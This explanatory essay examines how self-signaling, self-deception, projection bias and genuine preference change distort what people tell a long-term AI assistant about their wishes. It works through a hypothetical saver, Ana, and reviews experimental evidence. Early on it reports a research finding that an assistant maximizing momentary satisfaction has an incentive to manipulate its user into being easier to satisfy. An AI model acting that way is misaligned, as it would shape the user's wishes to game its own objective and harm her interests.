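# Self-signaling and self-deception in what people tell an AI assistant they want

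## A person's wishes, the assistant and the ways a report can be wrong

Self-signaling is doing or saying something partly because it is good news about oneself, even though it does not cause the trait it indicates. Someone who jogs in the rain partly to feel disciplined is self-signaling. Self-deception is coming to hold or assert a welcome belief against the evidence one has, though scholars dispute the exact definition. Economists, psychologists and philosophers studied both for decades without considering computers. Both now matter for AI assistants because an assistant that serves one person for years learns what that person wants largely from what they say, and what people say about their wishes is sometimes meant partly for themselves.

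Early versions of such assistants already exist. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) describes a move from one-off tools to persistent agents that handle a user's messages, files and schedule. In its tests of four memory systems and four language models, current memory was too weak to keep an agent's behavior up to date with a user's changing preferences.

### Whose wishes count

People's wishes change, so an assistant that serves someone for long enough has to decide which wishes to follow. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes Alice, who tells her assistant to refuse all her future requests for unhealthy food and later tells it to forget that and order fast food. The paper compares eight formal objectives that an assistant might pursue and finds a flaw in every one. An assistant that maximizes how satisfied Alice feels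 at each moment has an incentive to make her easier to satisfy, for instance by soothing her worries about her health. An assistant that sticks to what a person wanted at the start can lock them into wishes they would later have questioned. Other objectives are so restrictive that in many settings the assistant's best available action is to do nothing.

Philosophers have studied the same problem without AI assistants. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, imagines Fernando, who can bind himself now to give 10% of his pension to charity but knows that once he retires, he will prefer to give the money to his children. Pettigrew proposes combining the values of Fernando's past, present and future selves in a weighted average. Each of these selves is a time-slice, meaning the person at one period of life, treated as having their own wishes. An aggregation rule is a rule an assistant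 uses to combine the wishes of several time-slices into one decision. Cardiff University's *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, a short statement of Pettigrew's view, argues for counting future selves because they have to live with the decision, and past selves because they may have made the sacrifices that led to the present self's situation.

Some philosophers reject this picture. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that the weights are hard to set and that a bundle of time-slices leaves out the practical unity that makes someone a single person. The point about unity is a serious objection to Pettigrew's view. But anyone, including an assistant, who gives any weight to what Fernando used to want or will want still has to find out what that is.

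### One witness for every self

Fernando can tell an assistant what he wants now, what he remembers wanting and what he expects to want, but all three are reports from his present self. Stored conversations help somewhat with the past, though a statement from ten years ago records only what he chose to say then, with whatever faults it had at the time. There are no such records from his future self.

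*HabitusMem* (2026), a design for assistant memory, treats the user's current request both as the latest evidence about the user and as the source of the decision to be made. If an assistant weighs the interests of the user's selves at different times, the present self is then the only one who can report what the others want, even though it has its own stake in the outcome.

So far, assistants are not good at working out the other wishes without asking. In *HorizonBench*, Li, Paranjape and colleagues (2026) generated six months of conversation for each of 360 simulated users. In these histories, a life event changes a preference, and the user mentions the event without saying what they now prefer. The model must then pick which of five replies suits the user's current preferences. The best of 25 models chose correctly 52.8% of the time. The team deliberately made the test hard by keeping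 only questions that five models got wrong without the history, so the results don't show how often models make this mistake in everyday use.

Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, scored 27.0% and 58.0% on a sample of 200 questions when given only the relevant conversations. Adding one sentence in which the user states the change raised those scores by 22 and 11 points. For now, a plain statement from the user helps an assistant a great deal, and any error in the statement is likely to carry over into the assistant's decision.

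In a hypothetical example, Ana asks her assistant to set the share of her income that she saves. Her past self truly wanted 10%, her present self wants 6%, and three later selves will want 14%, 16% and 20%. The assistant doesn't have access to these figures, only to what Ana says today about all of them.

### Six reasons for a surprising report

Suppose Ana's answer differs from what the assistant expected given everything else it knows. She may be making a strategic misreport, which is a report the speaker knows to be false and makes to change what the assistant does. For example, she might want 6%, suspect that the assistant will average her answer with higher figures, and name a figure below 6% to lower the result.

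Impression management is also directed at other people, but the aim is to look good to them. Perhaps Ana's husband reads the account, or she dislikes sounding irresponsible even to a machine, so she names a respectable rate without caring much whether it takes effect.

People can have a motive to say flattering things about themselves even without an audience. In self-signaling, Ana says she wants to save more partly because saying so gives her favorable evidence about the kind of person she is. *Identity as Self-Image* (Bénabou and Henkel, 2025) reviews the economics of self-image, meaning a person's beliefs about their own traits, values and abilities. It describes double-blind experiments in which nobody, including the experimenter, can link a choice to the person who made it. Many participants still decline free information about how their choice will affect someone else, which a wish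 to impress the experimenter cannot easily explain.

A motivated belief is one that Ana's hopes have shaped along with the evidence. She sincerely remembers having always been relaxed about saving, or sincerely expects her older selves to agree with her, because either thought makes 6% more comfortable. She then reports exactly what she believes. (Whether people ever deceive themselves in this way on purpose is a question that divides philosophers.)

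Other mistakes, called unmotivated errors, are not caused by a wish. Ana may misremember a figure, confuse income before tax with income after it, or misjudge how her tastes will develop. Together with impression management, self-signaling and motivated belief, these errors make up the non-strategic distortions, which are gaps between report and wish that the speaker did not intend as a way to influence the assistant. Distinguishing them from strategic misreports matters in practice because a rule that removes the benefit of lying does not correct the report of a person who believes what she says.

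Ana may also have really changed her mind, in which case her report is right and the assistant's expectation is out of date. To calibrate their simulated users, Li and colleagues followed 160 people for 13 weeks. Participants described an event they had planned, picked six of their preferences that it might affect, and rated those preferences before the event and again two weeks later. After 17.5% of the events that went ahead, between two and five of the six ratings had moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale. With a threshold of one point, the share was 69.6%, though some of that is surely noise in how people fill in scales. Nearly all the participants were under forty, and two weeks is a short time, so the study cannot show how often a saver's wishes change between thirty and seventy. Even so, an assistant that treats every unexpected report as a distortion will often be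 wrong.

Real reports mix these causes. Ana can exaggerate a little for her husband, believe most of the exaggeration, and have moved slightly toward saving since last year.

### Projection bias

The standard unmotivated error about future wishes is projection bias. In *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility*, Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin (2003) define it as people's tendency to exaggerate how closely their future tastes will resemble their current ones. People usually predict the direction in which their tastes will change but underestimate the size of the change.

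The three economists write u(c, s) for the satisfaction a person gets from consuming c in state s, where the state can be hunger, habit, mood or anything else that shifts tastes. Someone now in state s′ who tries to predict their satisfaction in a later state s arrives at

ũ(c, s | s′) = (1 − α) u(c, s) + α u(c, s′)

with α between 0 and 1. At α = 0 the forecast is accurate. At α = 1 the person expects the later self to have exactly today's tastes.

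A snack experiment by Read and van Leeuwen, which Loewenstein and colleagues cite as evidence, shows the pattern. Office workers chose a snack to receive a week later, either late in the afternoon, when they could expect to be hungry, or straight after lunch. Some chose while hungry and others just after eating.

| State when choosing | Unhealthy choice for a hungry time | Unhealthy choice for after lunch |
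|---|---|---|
| Hungry | 78% | 42% |
| Just eaten | 56% | 26% |

If workers' choices show their true tastes when their current hunger matches the hunger they are choosing for, then hunger raises the share of unhealthy choices by 52 percentage points. Workers who had just eaten allowed for only 30 of those points when they chose for a hungry afternoon, so they picked fruit too often. Hungry workers allowed for 36 when they chose for after lunch, so they picked chocolate and crisps too often. A wish to seem disciplined would have pushed both groups toward fruit, which is a good reason to call this error unmotivated.

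An experiment with coffee mugs gave the same result with money at stake. People who owned a mug asked $6.37 for it on average, while people without one offered $1.85. Owners guessed that buyers would pay $3.93, and buyers guessed that owners would ask $4.39, although the experimenters rewarded accurate guesses. Both groups knew that ownership raises the price people put on a mug, but they underestimated by how much.

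The medical evidence covers longer periods and is harder to interpret. On a scale from 0 (as bad as death) to 1 (perfect health), people who are not on dialysis predict that their quality of life on it would be 0.39, whereas patients report 0.56. Patients and non-patients might use the scale differently, but Loewenstein and colleagues cite work in which a more precise scale widened the gap. They also concede that noise may be an exception, because people seem to expect to get used to it but tend to find it more irritating over time.

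Saving is one of the cases they work through. People get used to a standard of living, and a person with projection bias underestimates how much spending today will raise what they need tomorrow. Such a person spends too much early in life and, once used to the higher spending, saves less than planned.

Projection bias would pull Ana's forecasts toward her current 6%. If the assistant asks what she will want later, when she will want 20%, she will name a figure in between. A convenient belief that her older selves share her outlook would pull her forecasts the same way, so the direction of the error is not enough to show a motive.

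It is uncertain how strong the pull is over thirty years. The snack study looked one week ahead, and a study of people waiting for kidney transplants looked one year ahead. Li and colleagues followed 160 people, who also forecast their own ratings up to twelve weeks ahead. These forecasts allow a direct test of projection bias, because the bias should make them flatter than the ratings people later gave.

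### Why Ana cannot simply look

Two lines of work suggest that even Ana's report of what she wants right now is partly guesswork.

The psychologist Daryl Bem proposed self-perception theory in 1965. According to EBSCO's *Self-perception theory (SPT)*, its first postulate is that people learn about their own attitudes and emotions partly by inferring them from their own behavior and its circumstances. The second is that when inner cues are weak or ambiguous, the person is "functionally in the same position as an outside observer", as Bem wrote in 1972 in a passage quoted in Psychology Fanatic's *Self-Perception Theory*.

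Ana notices how little she saved last year and concludes that saving cannot matter much to her. She can also hear herself tell the assistant that she wants to save more, and conclude that she is a saver at heart. Bénabou and Henkel start from the assumption that people know their own motives imperfectly. If Ana knew hers perfectly, she could learn nothing about them from what she said, and self-signaling would have no point.

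Bem's evidence is outward behavior, whereas the philosopher Krista Lawlor looks at inner experience. In *Knowing What One Wants*, Lawlor (2009) describes Katherine, who is watching her son sleep when the words "have another" come into her head. Katherine wonders whether she wants a second child. She notices that she lingers over the memory of holding a newborn, and that she feels something that could be envy when an acquaintance announces a pregnancy. She tries out the sentence "I want another child" and waits to see whether it seems right. It may not, because she may realize that her daydreams are all about a child just like the one she has, and that she wants to have his childhood over again.

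On Lawlor's account, Katherine infers what causes these inner promptings, and she can be wrong. An accurate self-description tends to explain the daydreams and to change what follows them, so that the person moves from asking "do I want this?" to asking "how might we?". Neither sign is conclusive, because some people find not knowing so uncomfortable that they seize on the first answer and try to live up to it.

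Lawlor allows that people may recognize simple desires, such as wanting a cold drink, without having to work them out, but wanting a particular savings rate is much less simple.

Lawlor is arguing against philosophers who think that people ordinarily don't have to discover what they desire. Sydney Shoemaker holds that a rational person who has a desire and understands the concept of desire thereby knows about it. Charles Taylor holds that interpreting one's feelings helps to make them what they are. Richard Moran holds that a person normally answers "do I want this?" by deciding whether it is worth wanting.

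If Taylor or Moran is right about Ana's case, then when she thinks it over and tells the assistant she wants to save more, she may be forming that wish as she speaks. The assistant would then be wrong to record her statement as an error. On Lawlor's view, she could be sincere and careful but still mistaken. Lawlor's description seems closer to how people puzzle over large decisions, but it need not hold for every wish.

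*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews experimental evidence that people often form their preferences as they are asked about them. The preferences they express vary with the wording of the question and with whether they have to choose between options, rate them or price them. Ana might therefore express a different wish if the assistant asks for a percentage than if it asks what she would give up each month. The figures of 10%, 6%, 14%, 16% and 20% rest on the simplifying assumption that each of her selves wants one definite rate.

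## The self-signaling model

If Ana learns what she wants partly by hearing what she says, she has a reason to say things she would like to hear. Ronit Bodner and Drazen Prelec turned this idea into a formal model in 1995. In the model, a person wants a choice to bring good results and also to be good news about what kind of person they are.

### Results and news

The model concerns a trait that matters to a person and that they cannot observe by looking inward, but that their actions may reveal. The trait could be generosity, willpower or, in Ana's case, how much she really wants to save. The letter θ stands for any value the trait might have, and θ° for its actual value.

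Ana chooses an action x, here the savings rate she reports. Her outcome utility, u(x, θ°), is the value she gets from the results of that choice. It depends on θ° because the same savings rate suits a keen saver better than a reluctant one. Prelec and Bodner (2003), in *Self-signaling and self-control*, define it as the utility she would get from x if she had no choice. For example, a charitable contribution collected through a tax still feels better to a generous person than to a selfish one.

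Ana does not know θ°. Her self-image is a probability distribution, p(θ), over the values it might have. A second function, v(θ), gives the pleasure or pain she would feel if an infallible psychological test told her the answer. Before she speaks, her self-esteem is the average Σ v(θ)p(θ). Her report then gives her evidence about herself, and her self-image changes to p(θ|x), the probability of each value given that she said x. Diagnostic utility is the resulting gain or loss in self-esteem:

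Σ v(θ)p(θ|x) − Σ v(θ)p(θ)

The second sum is the same whatever she says, so Mijović-Prelec and Prelec (2010), in *Self-deception as self-signalling*, leave it out and write total utility as

V(x, θ°) = u(x, θ°) + λ Σ v(θ)p(θ|x)

where λ is the weight Ana puts on good news about herself. If λ is zero, she reports whichever rate suits her best.

In the model, θ° affects Ana's choice even though she doesn't know its value. Prelec and Bodner's explanation is that the part of the mind that chooses responds to the trait, although the conscious mind cannot observe it directly. For example, people cannot work out their tolerance for cold water by imagining it, but their tolerance still determines when they pull their hand out.

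Mijović-Prelec and Prelec describe the two parts as an actor and an interpreter. The actor has private motives and makes the choice. The interpreter sees only the choice, infers the motive behind it and grades that motive. The interpreter wants the grade to be correct, while the actor wants a better grade than it deserves. The researchers admit that these inner characters are speculative, and that the same equations would describe one person deceiving another. So behavior that fits the model does not by itself show that the speaker is the one being fooled.

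The function v determines the direction of the bias. Ana's report would be pushed upward whether she values being prudent for its own sake or only because prudent people have money at seventy. Someone who valued being carefree about money would have a reason to report a lower rate than they wanted. Prelec and Bodner give the example of a person who would benefit from joining a dating service but hesitates because signing up would confirm that they had failed to find a partner in the usual way. Such a person might also tell an assistant that they aren't looking for anyone.

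### Why this is not evidential decision theory

Choosing an act because it is good news resembles evidential decision theory, a well-known position in the philosophy of rational choice. *EDT and the Ostrich* explains that, under this theory, people should judge acts by how far they indicate good outcomes, rather than by how far they cause them, as in causal decision theory.

The evidential formula is Σ U(x, S)p(S|x), where S is a state of the world, U(x, S) is the utility of doing x in that state, and p(S|x) is the probability of the state given the act. It looks like the second term of the self-signaling equation, but Mijović-Prelec and Prelec point out that it omits the actual trait, θ°. The formula would give the same answer for two people with the same self-image and values, even if one secretly wanted to save far more than the other. In the self-signaling model, their hidden wishes lead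 them toward different reports, which is why a report can be informative.

An evidential reasoner may favor an act because it is evidence of a good outcome, even if the act does nothing to cause that outcome. In the self-signaling model, Ana's diagnostic utility is a feeling, which her statement does cause, even though it does not cause the trait. A causal decision theorist could therefore count the feeling as an ordinary consequence of speaking. Another difference is that Bodner and Prelec's model describes how people behave, whereas the two decision theories are about how people should behave.

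### Two ways to read one's own words

To complete the model, one has to say how Ana gets from her report to her new self-image. Bodner and Prelec consider two rules.

With face-value inference, Ana interprets her report as if her wish for good news had not influenced it. After saying 15%, she concludes that 15% suits her best. In symbols, p(θ|x) > 0 only if u(x, θ) ≥ u(y, θ) for every other report y she could have made.

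With discounting inference, which the literature calls the rational rule, total utility V replaces u in that condition. Ana now allows that a reluctant saver might also have said 15%, for the pleasure of hearing it. Prelec and Bodner use the example of someone who gives 25 cents to the poor. The pleasure of feeling generous would make the gift worthwhile even without any real concern for the poor, so a donor who discounts properly cannot treat it as proof of altruism.

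Under discounting, what Ana says depends on what she would infer about herself from saying it, and that inference depends on which kinds of people would say it. The model's solution is therefore an equilibrium, in which her choices are the best available given her inferences, and her inferences are correct given her choices.

Full discounting requires people to be ignorant of their traits but well informed about their vanity, a combination that Prelec and Bodner concede may look odd. They think face-value inference may be close to the truth, since people's views of themselves tend to be too positive. Prelec (2011), in *Decision Analysis from a Neo-Calvinist Point of View*, also calls it perhaps the more realistic rule. Bénabou and Henkel see good evidence that people are at least partly naive in this way. For example, people who selectively remember flattering feedback end up with inflated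 beliefs about their intelligence, which would not happen on average if they corrected for their selective memory. Most people probably fall somewhere between the two rules.

### What a person believes, says and feels

Mijović-Prelec and Prelec use the two rules to distinguish two forms of self-deception. They begin with an incident that one of them witnessed at a gathering of doctoral students. A woman who had nothing to show for about six years in the program announced that she would finish her dissertation within the year. When a friend laughed and said she was never going to finish it, she threw a glass of sherry in his face.

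She may have believed what she said, with her repeated announcements taking the place of the progress she hadn't made. Or she may have known she hadn't made it, felt compelled to say she had, and resented being made to face that.

The model has three levels of belief. Deep belief (θ°) drives what a person does, including what they say, and is largely hidden from them. Stated belief (x) is what they say. Experienced belief (p(θ|x)) is what they feel to be true once they have said it, and it governs their emotions.

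A person attempts self-deception when their stated belief differs from their deep belief. The attempt succeeds if their experienced belief comes to match the statement. Under face-value inference, every attempt succeeds, which fits the first reading of the student. Under discounting inference, the statement may leave experienced belief almost unchanged. In that case, the student's announcement is a kind of ritual, and her lingering doubt would explain why the joke stung.

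The original model was about traits. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec extend it to beliefs about the world by treating a person's own reading of the evidence as the hidden characteristic. For example, a husband may notice suspicious facts about his wife and be unsure what he really thinks of them. What he says about the marriage then gives him evidence of his own opinion.

When Ana reports a wish, her assistant hears only the stated level. Asking whether she is sure would reveal the experienced level at best. If she takes her own words at face value, she will sincerely say yes, and her answer will add nothing to the original report.

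### Why disbelief does not stop the flattery

In the model, people often keep flattering themselves even when they see through the flattery, because discounting weakens flattering statements much more than unflattering ones.

If the student says "I will finish on schedule", she gets little reassurance, since she would have said it anyway. But if she said "I will not finish on schedule", she would believe it completely, because nobody says that to feel better. She makes the hopeful statement to avoid making the other one, which keeps the question open. Prelec and Bodner compare this to compulsive hand-washing. Washing does not convince people that their hands are clean, but they wash because not washing would convince them that their hands are dirty.

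Mijović-Prelec and Prelec work out how strong the motive, λ, has to be in a simple task. Someone guesses which of two categories an unseen symbol will belong to, then sees the symbol and classifies it. A correct guess is worth a, and a correct classification is worth c. Suppose the guess was wrong and, deep down, the person can tell. Admitting the error earns c. Classifying the symbol to match the guess forfeits c but leaves the person believing there is an even chance that the guess was right, which is worth λa/2. Matching the guess is therefore better whenever λ exceeds 2c/a. Above that threshold, the person always confirms the guess and so learns nothing from the classification.

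The same logic works when the trait varies continuously. Prelec and Bodner imagine Tom, who faces a sexual temptation and would hate to discover that he has a strong appetite for such things. He rates his appetite on a scale from 0 to 1 and starts with an estimate of 0.5. If men like Tom almost always abstain, abstaining leaves his estimate near 0.5, while a single lapse pushes it close to 1. Tom therefore gets less comfort from behaving well when it is more normal to do so, and a lapse would hurt him more.

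### Ana's two possible reports

For example, suppose Ana is either a low type, who wants to save 6% of her income, or a high type, who wants to save 15%. She thinks the two are equally likely, but she is in fact a low type. She can report either 6 or 15. Finding out she was a high type would be worth 10 to her, finding out she was a low type would be worth 0, and λ is 0.4.

The letter q stands for how far her report moves the outcome, from 0 if the assistant ignores it to 1 if the assistant does as she says. A low type who reports 15 loses 3q because she ends up saving more than she wants. A high type has no reason to report 6 and always reports 15.

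Under face-value inference, Ana is convinced that she is a high type if she reports 15 and a low type if she reports 6. Reporting 15 instead of 6 therefore gains her 0.4 × (10 − 0) = 4. The loss from inflating is never more than 3, so a low type inflates her report whenever q is above zero and becomes wrongly certain that she is a high type.

Now suppose that Ana discounts, and that every low type inflates. Everyone then says 15, so saying it leaves the probability that she is a high type at 0.5. Nobody says 6, so the model needs a rule for what she would conclude if she did. Prelec suggests attributing an unexpected act to the type that would lose least by it, which here is the low type. A report of 15 then leaves her with an expected value of 5, and a report of 6 leaves her with 0. By inflating, she gains 0.4 × 5 = 2 and loses 3q, so the gain is larger whenever q is below 2/3.

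If q = 0.5, inflating costs Ana 1.5 in savings and leaves her self-image unchanged. Telling the truth would cost her nothing in savings but would lower her diagnostic utility by 2. She inflates because the loss in savings is smaller, even though she doesn't believe any of what she says.

When q is above 2/3, inflating costs more than 2, so it can no longer be worthwhile for every low type. But they cannot all tell the truth either. If they did, a report of 15 would prove that the speaker was a high type, the gain would go back up to 4, and each of them would want to inflate again. In equilibrium, low types inflate some of the time. If they do so with probability m, a report of 15 comes from a high type with probability 1/(1 + m), and the gain from making it is 4/(1 + m). Setting this equal to the cost, 3q, gives

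m = 4/(3q) − 1

At q = 1, m is one third. Out of 600 people in Ana's position, all 300 high types and 100 of the 300 low types would report 15, so the report would be true 75% of the time.

| q | Cost of inflating | Low types who inflate, face-value inference | Low types who inflate, discounting inference | Reports of 15 that are true, discounting inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.3 | All | All | 50% |
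| 0.5 | 1.5 | All | All | 50% |
| 0.8 | 2.4 | All | 67% | 60% |
| 1 | 3.0 | All | 33% | 75% |

This signaling does not change the average self-image of people who discount. At q = 1, the 400 who say 15 each think it 75% likely that they are high types, and the 200 who say 6 know that they are not. The average is 50%, the same as before anyone spoke. Prelec and Bodner conclude that, in general, people who discount fully cannot improve their self-image on average. People who take themselves at face value do improve theirs, but they end up wrong about themselves.

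The example uses numbers that make inflation attractive, and other numbers would give honest reports. With λ at 0.25, a low type would gain at most 2.5 from inflating, and at q = 1 she would tell the truth. Prelec works through a similar case, in which a smoker is trying to quit. Good news about the future is worth 2 to him. Smoking a cigarette now is worth 1 if he believes deep down that he will never smoke again, and 3 if he believes that he always will. He smokes only in the second case, so whether he smokes reveals his deep belief perfectly. A report or an act is informative when the types differ enough in how much they gain or lose by it.

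The example also allows Ana only two answers. If she could name any figure, a high type who wanted 15% might say 18% to set herself apart from the low types who were saying 15%. Prelec and Bodner expect this escalation wherever people discount, because ordinary good behavior no longer sets anyone apart once everyone imitates it. An assistant could then be wrong to trust a high figure even from a keen saver.

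### Reports that count for little

In the example, Ana's report is least reliable when it has the least effect, because as q falls she loses less by inflating but gets the same pleasure from the news. This pattern does not depend on discounting. If λ were 0.2, a low type who took her words at face value would gain 2 from inflating, and she too would inflate only when q was below 2/3.

Prelec and Bodner reach the same result for resolutions that may never take effect. If there is only some probability that a temptation will arise, a person who must decide in advance how to respond multiplies the outcome utility of giving in by that probability. The diagnostic utility of resolving to abstain stays the same. A small act can reveal as much about someone as a large one: taking a dollar from the collection plate shows that you are a thief just as surely as taking all of it. (Experiments in which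 a promised gift might never be collected have given mixed support to this prediction.)

Delay works the same way as uncertainty. People get good news about their character as soon as they make a resolution, but they don't have to give anything up until later, so they may resolve to be virtuous and then change their minds when the time comes. If Ana tells her assistant that she wants to save 15% starting next January, she feels prudent today and gives up nothing until the new year.

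In the model, an assistant that casually asks Ana what sort of saver she is invites a more distorted answer than one that asks whether to move the money tonight, even though the casual question seems harmless and puts no pressure on her. An assistant that gives her report only a small weight, because it also counts the wishes of other time-slices, lowers q and may make the report worse, to a degree that depends on its aggregation rule.

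The argument fails when q is exactly zero. Neither type then loses anything by giving either figure, so within the model Ana no longer has a clear reason to read one answer as a sign of prudence and the other as a sign of imprudence. Prelec and Bodner observe that few people would wait for hours to vote at a broken polling booth, even though a single vote is unlikely to decide an election at a working one. People seem to need some chance that an act will count before they can take it as a sign of who they are, so the worst reports should come from questions that matter a little rather than from those that don't matter at all.

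### When the later self forgets why

In Bodner and Prelec's model, the speaker and the audience exist at the same moment. *Willpower and Personal Rules* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2004) separates them in time. In its model, people are tempted to put immediate pleasure ahead of their long-run interests, and they don't know how strong their willpower is. Later they remember what they did but cannot reliably recall the feelings and motives behind it, so they judge their willpower by their actions. Knowing this, they resist temptation today partly to avoid leaving evidence of weak willpower for tomorrow. Bénabou and Henkel explain that the forgetting is essential because someone who remembered the motive would have nothing to infer.

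Bénabou and Tirole write about conduct under temptation, but their reasoning also applies to statements. Ana might know today that she wants to save 6%, but say 15% for the benefit of her future self, who will remember the figure next year but not the doubts that went with it. The memory-based version doesn't require any part of her mind to be hidden from the rest while she speaks, so it is easier to accept for anyone who is uneasy about inner actors and interpreters. However, it explains less well why a flattering statement should feel good immediately.

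The two versions also differ in what the good news does. In Bodner and Prelec's equation, it is only a pleasure. In Bénabou and Tirole's model, confidence in one's willpower affects later behavior. People who trust themselves resist temptation more, and a lapse makes further lapses more likely. If Ana comes to believe she is a saver, she may save more. Her inflated report would still misstate what she wants today, but an assistant that corrected it could weaken a resolution that was helping her. The same mechanism can also do harm, because people who fear looking weak to themselves may follow their rules so rigidly that they become misers or workaholics. The model predicts that this is most common when self-confidence is low and excuses are hard to verify.

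Memory is a problem for both versions. Ana should have learned so much about herself from a lifetime of choices that one more report would hardly matter. To get around this, Prelec and Bodner assume that people forget their earlier choices each time. In defense, they point out that anyone who has given a bad lecture knows how easily the latest performance outweighs a long record.

An assistant with a permanent memory can remind Ana of what she said years ago. Bénabou and Tirole find that people restrain themselves more when they are more likely to be reminded of their lapses. By the same reasoning, Ana would have more cause to say things that flatter her if the assistant would later quote them back to her. If it also kept her reasons and hesitations and showed them with the figure, she would have less to infer from the figure alone.

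## Experiments in which people act to convince themselves

In the self-signaling model, people will sometimes give something up to perform an act that changes only what they can believe about themselves. To test this, a researcher needs an act that indicates something good without causing it. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec treat a 1984 experiment, which predates the model by eleven years, as their prototype.

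### An arm in cold water

In *Causal versus diagnostic contingencies*, Quattrone and Tversky (1984) asked 38 undergraduates to hold a forearm in circulating cold water until they could no longer stand it. The researchers then told them, falsely, that people are born with one of two types of heart, that one type brings a longer and healthier life, and that exercise affects tolerance for cold differently in the two types. Some students heard that exercise increases tolerance in people with the healthier type, and others that it decreases it. All the students then pedaled an exercise bike for a minute and put their arm back in the water.

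Most of the students changed how long they kept an arm in cold water in the direction they had been told indicated a healthy heart. Keeping an arm in cold water can't give anyone a better heart, so they gained only a better test result. Some endured more pain to get it, while others took the arm out sooner. Neither practice nor the exercise itself can explain the result, because each would have shifted everyone in the same direction, and the two groups had been told opposite stories. Expectation is harder to rule out. A student who assumed she was healthy, and so expected the cold to hurt less the second time, might have felt less pain without any wish to influence the test.

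The researchers also asked the students whether they had tried to change their tolerance. Nine said they had and 29 said they had not, according to PsyBlog's *Self-Deception In Psychology* (2023). About 60% of those who denied trying believed they had the healthier heart, compared with about 20% of those who admitted it.

The two ways of reading one's own acts would produce that difference. The deniers took their tolerance at face value and felt reassured, while the admitters discounted it and gained nothing from their effort. But the 20% was only two people out of nine, and the students sorted themselves into the two groups, so someone already gloomy about her heart may have found it easier to admit that she had tried.

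Pain is well suited to this kind of denial. Quattrone and Tversky suggested, in a passage that Mele (1997), in *Real self-deception*, quotes, that most people think pain thresholds are outside their control, so a student who held out for longer could tell herself that she hadn't done it on purpose. (Mele, a philosopher, doubts that the deniers knew at any level what they were doing.)

In a second experiment in the same paper, Quattrone and Tversky studied what people say they will do. They gave 315 undergraduates one of two theories about which voters decide elections. Under one theory, students could imagine that by voting they would induce like-minded people to vote too. Students who read that theory were more likely to say they would vote, although a single vote had the same effect under both. The researchers had changed a stated intention by changing only what the act would indicate,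 though here the good news was about the election rather than the student's character.

### Not noticing the effort

Thirty years later, *Effort denial in self-deception* (Fernbach, Hagmayer and Sloman, 2014) came closest to replicating the cold-water study. It presented women's tolerance for pain as a sign of the future quality of their skin. The women changed their tolerance in the favorable direction, but their ratings of their own effort went in the opposite direction. The same thing happened in a second experiment, in which participants searched for hidden pictures and believed that their performance reflected their self-control.

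According to the researchers, this happens because a person can attribute almost any act either to her own choice or to something outside her conscious control. The act is good evidence about her skin or her self-control only in the second case, and people who are unsure how much each explanation applies can shift their belief toward the one that suits them. The later experiments support the general pattern of people changing their behavior and denying it, but they were not exact repeats, so the figures of 60% and 20% still come only from the original 38 students.

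If self-deception depends on uncertainty, precise information should make it harder. Sloman, Fernbach and Hagmayer (2010), in *Self-deception requires vagueness*, tested this in four experiments in which participants tracked dots on a screen. They asked everyone to go as fast as possible, but told some that speed indicated above-average intelligence and others that it indicated below-average intelligence. Participants deceived themselves when feedback on their performance was vague, but not when it gave exact values.

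If the finding applies to saving as well as speed, Ana will find it easier to believe she is a keen saver when her assistant tells her she has saved "a fair amount" than when it tells her she has saved 4% of her income.

### Seeing what one has guessed

In most experiments on self-deception, participants lose nothing by deceiving themselves. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec wanted to know whether people would deceive themselves repeatedly when it cost them money, and whether the amount of self-deception would depend on the incentives.

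They showed 85 Princeton students 100 Korean characters, one at a time, and asked whether each looked more male or more female. They excluded anyone familiar with the script. An answer counted as correct if it matched what a majority of an earlier group had said, and each correct answer earned two cents. The students also rated their confidence from 1 to 5 and got no feedback.

In the second phase, the students saw the same characters in a different order. This time they guessed whether each character would be male or female before it appeared, then saw it and classified it again. Each correct guess and each correct classification earned two cents. In one group, a $40 bonus also went to the three students with the most accurate guesses, and in the other it went to the three with the most accurate classifications.

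The researchers worked out how strong the motive has to be in this guessing task. A student who classifies a character to match her guess, against her own impression, cannot make the guess right, because the earlier group has already settled the answer. She only gets to feel that she still has a chance at $40. The model predicts that students will do this more when the bonus is for guesses than when it is for classifications.

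The researchers compared each student's second classification with the guess and with the first classification.

| What the student did | Bonus for guesses | Bonus for classifications |
|---|---|---|
| Guessed in line with her first classification and kept to it | 43.8% | 42.2% |
| Guessed against her first classification but kept to it | 24.3% | 27.8% |
| Guessed against her first classification and switched to match the guess | 23.4% | 18.3% |
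| Guessed in line with her first classification and switched away from it | 8.6% | 11.7% |

Some switching is inconsistency, since many of the characters are ambiguous. A student whose guesses had no influence on her would switch toward them as often as away from them, so the last row is a baseline for error. Switches toward the guess exceeded that baseline by 14.8 percentage points when the bonus was for guesses, and by 6.6 points when it was for classifications. The bias was statistically detectable in 73% of individual students in the first group and 53% in the second.

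Even without a motive, a guess might also affect what people see, because the word "male" is fresh in their minds. That could explain why both groups showed some bias. The difference between the groups is better evidence of a motive, though students offered a bonus for classifying had more reason to look carefully. Some students may also have misunderstood the rules and thought their own classification would decide whether the guess counted.

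The bias reduced accuracy. The 30 students with the strongest bias had been the most accurate in the first phase, at 66.2%, compared with 61.5% for students with no detectable bias. In the second phase their accuracy fell to 62.8%. At two cents a character, that drop cost them about seven cents each, apart from any effect on the bonus. The experiment is good evidence that people will pay a little for encouraging news, but it leaves open whether they would give up a much larger sum, such as a pension.

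### Confidence and speed

Because the guesses were blind, an unbiased student should have confirmed about half of them. Students with no detectable bias confirmed 53%, those with a moderate bias 63%, and those with a strong bias 76%.

To estimate how much comfort the students got from this, Mijović-Prelec and Prelec compared their confidence in the first and second classifications of the same character. Confirming a guess raised confidence most in students who confirmed about 65% of their guesses, and the gain was smaller at higher rates. The researchers explain that a student can attribute a success rate slightly above half to luck, but has reason to be suspicious if she is right three times out of four about characters she has not yet seen.

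The moderate group gained confidence when they confirmed a guess. The strongly biased group did not, but they lost confidence when they admitted a guess was wrong. This fits the model's account of people who discount their own flattery. The evidence for this part is thinner than the evidence for the bias itself, because the loss of confidence was only marginally significant and the researchers inferred awareness from confirmation rates instead of measuring it.

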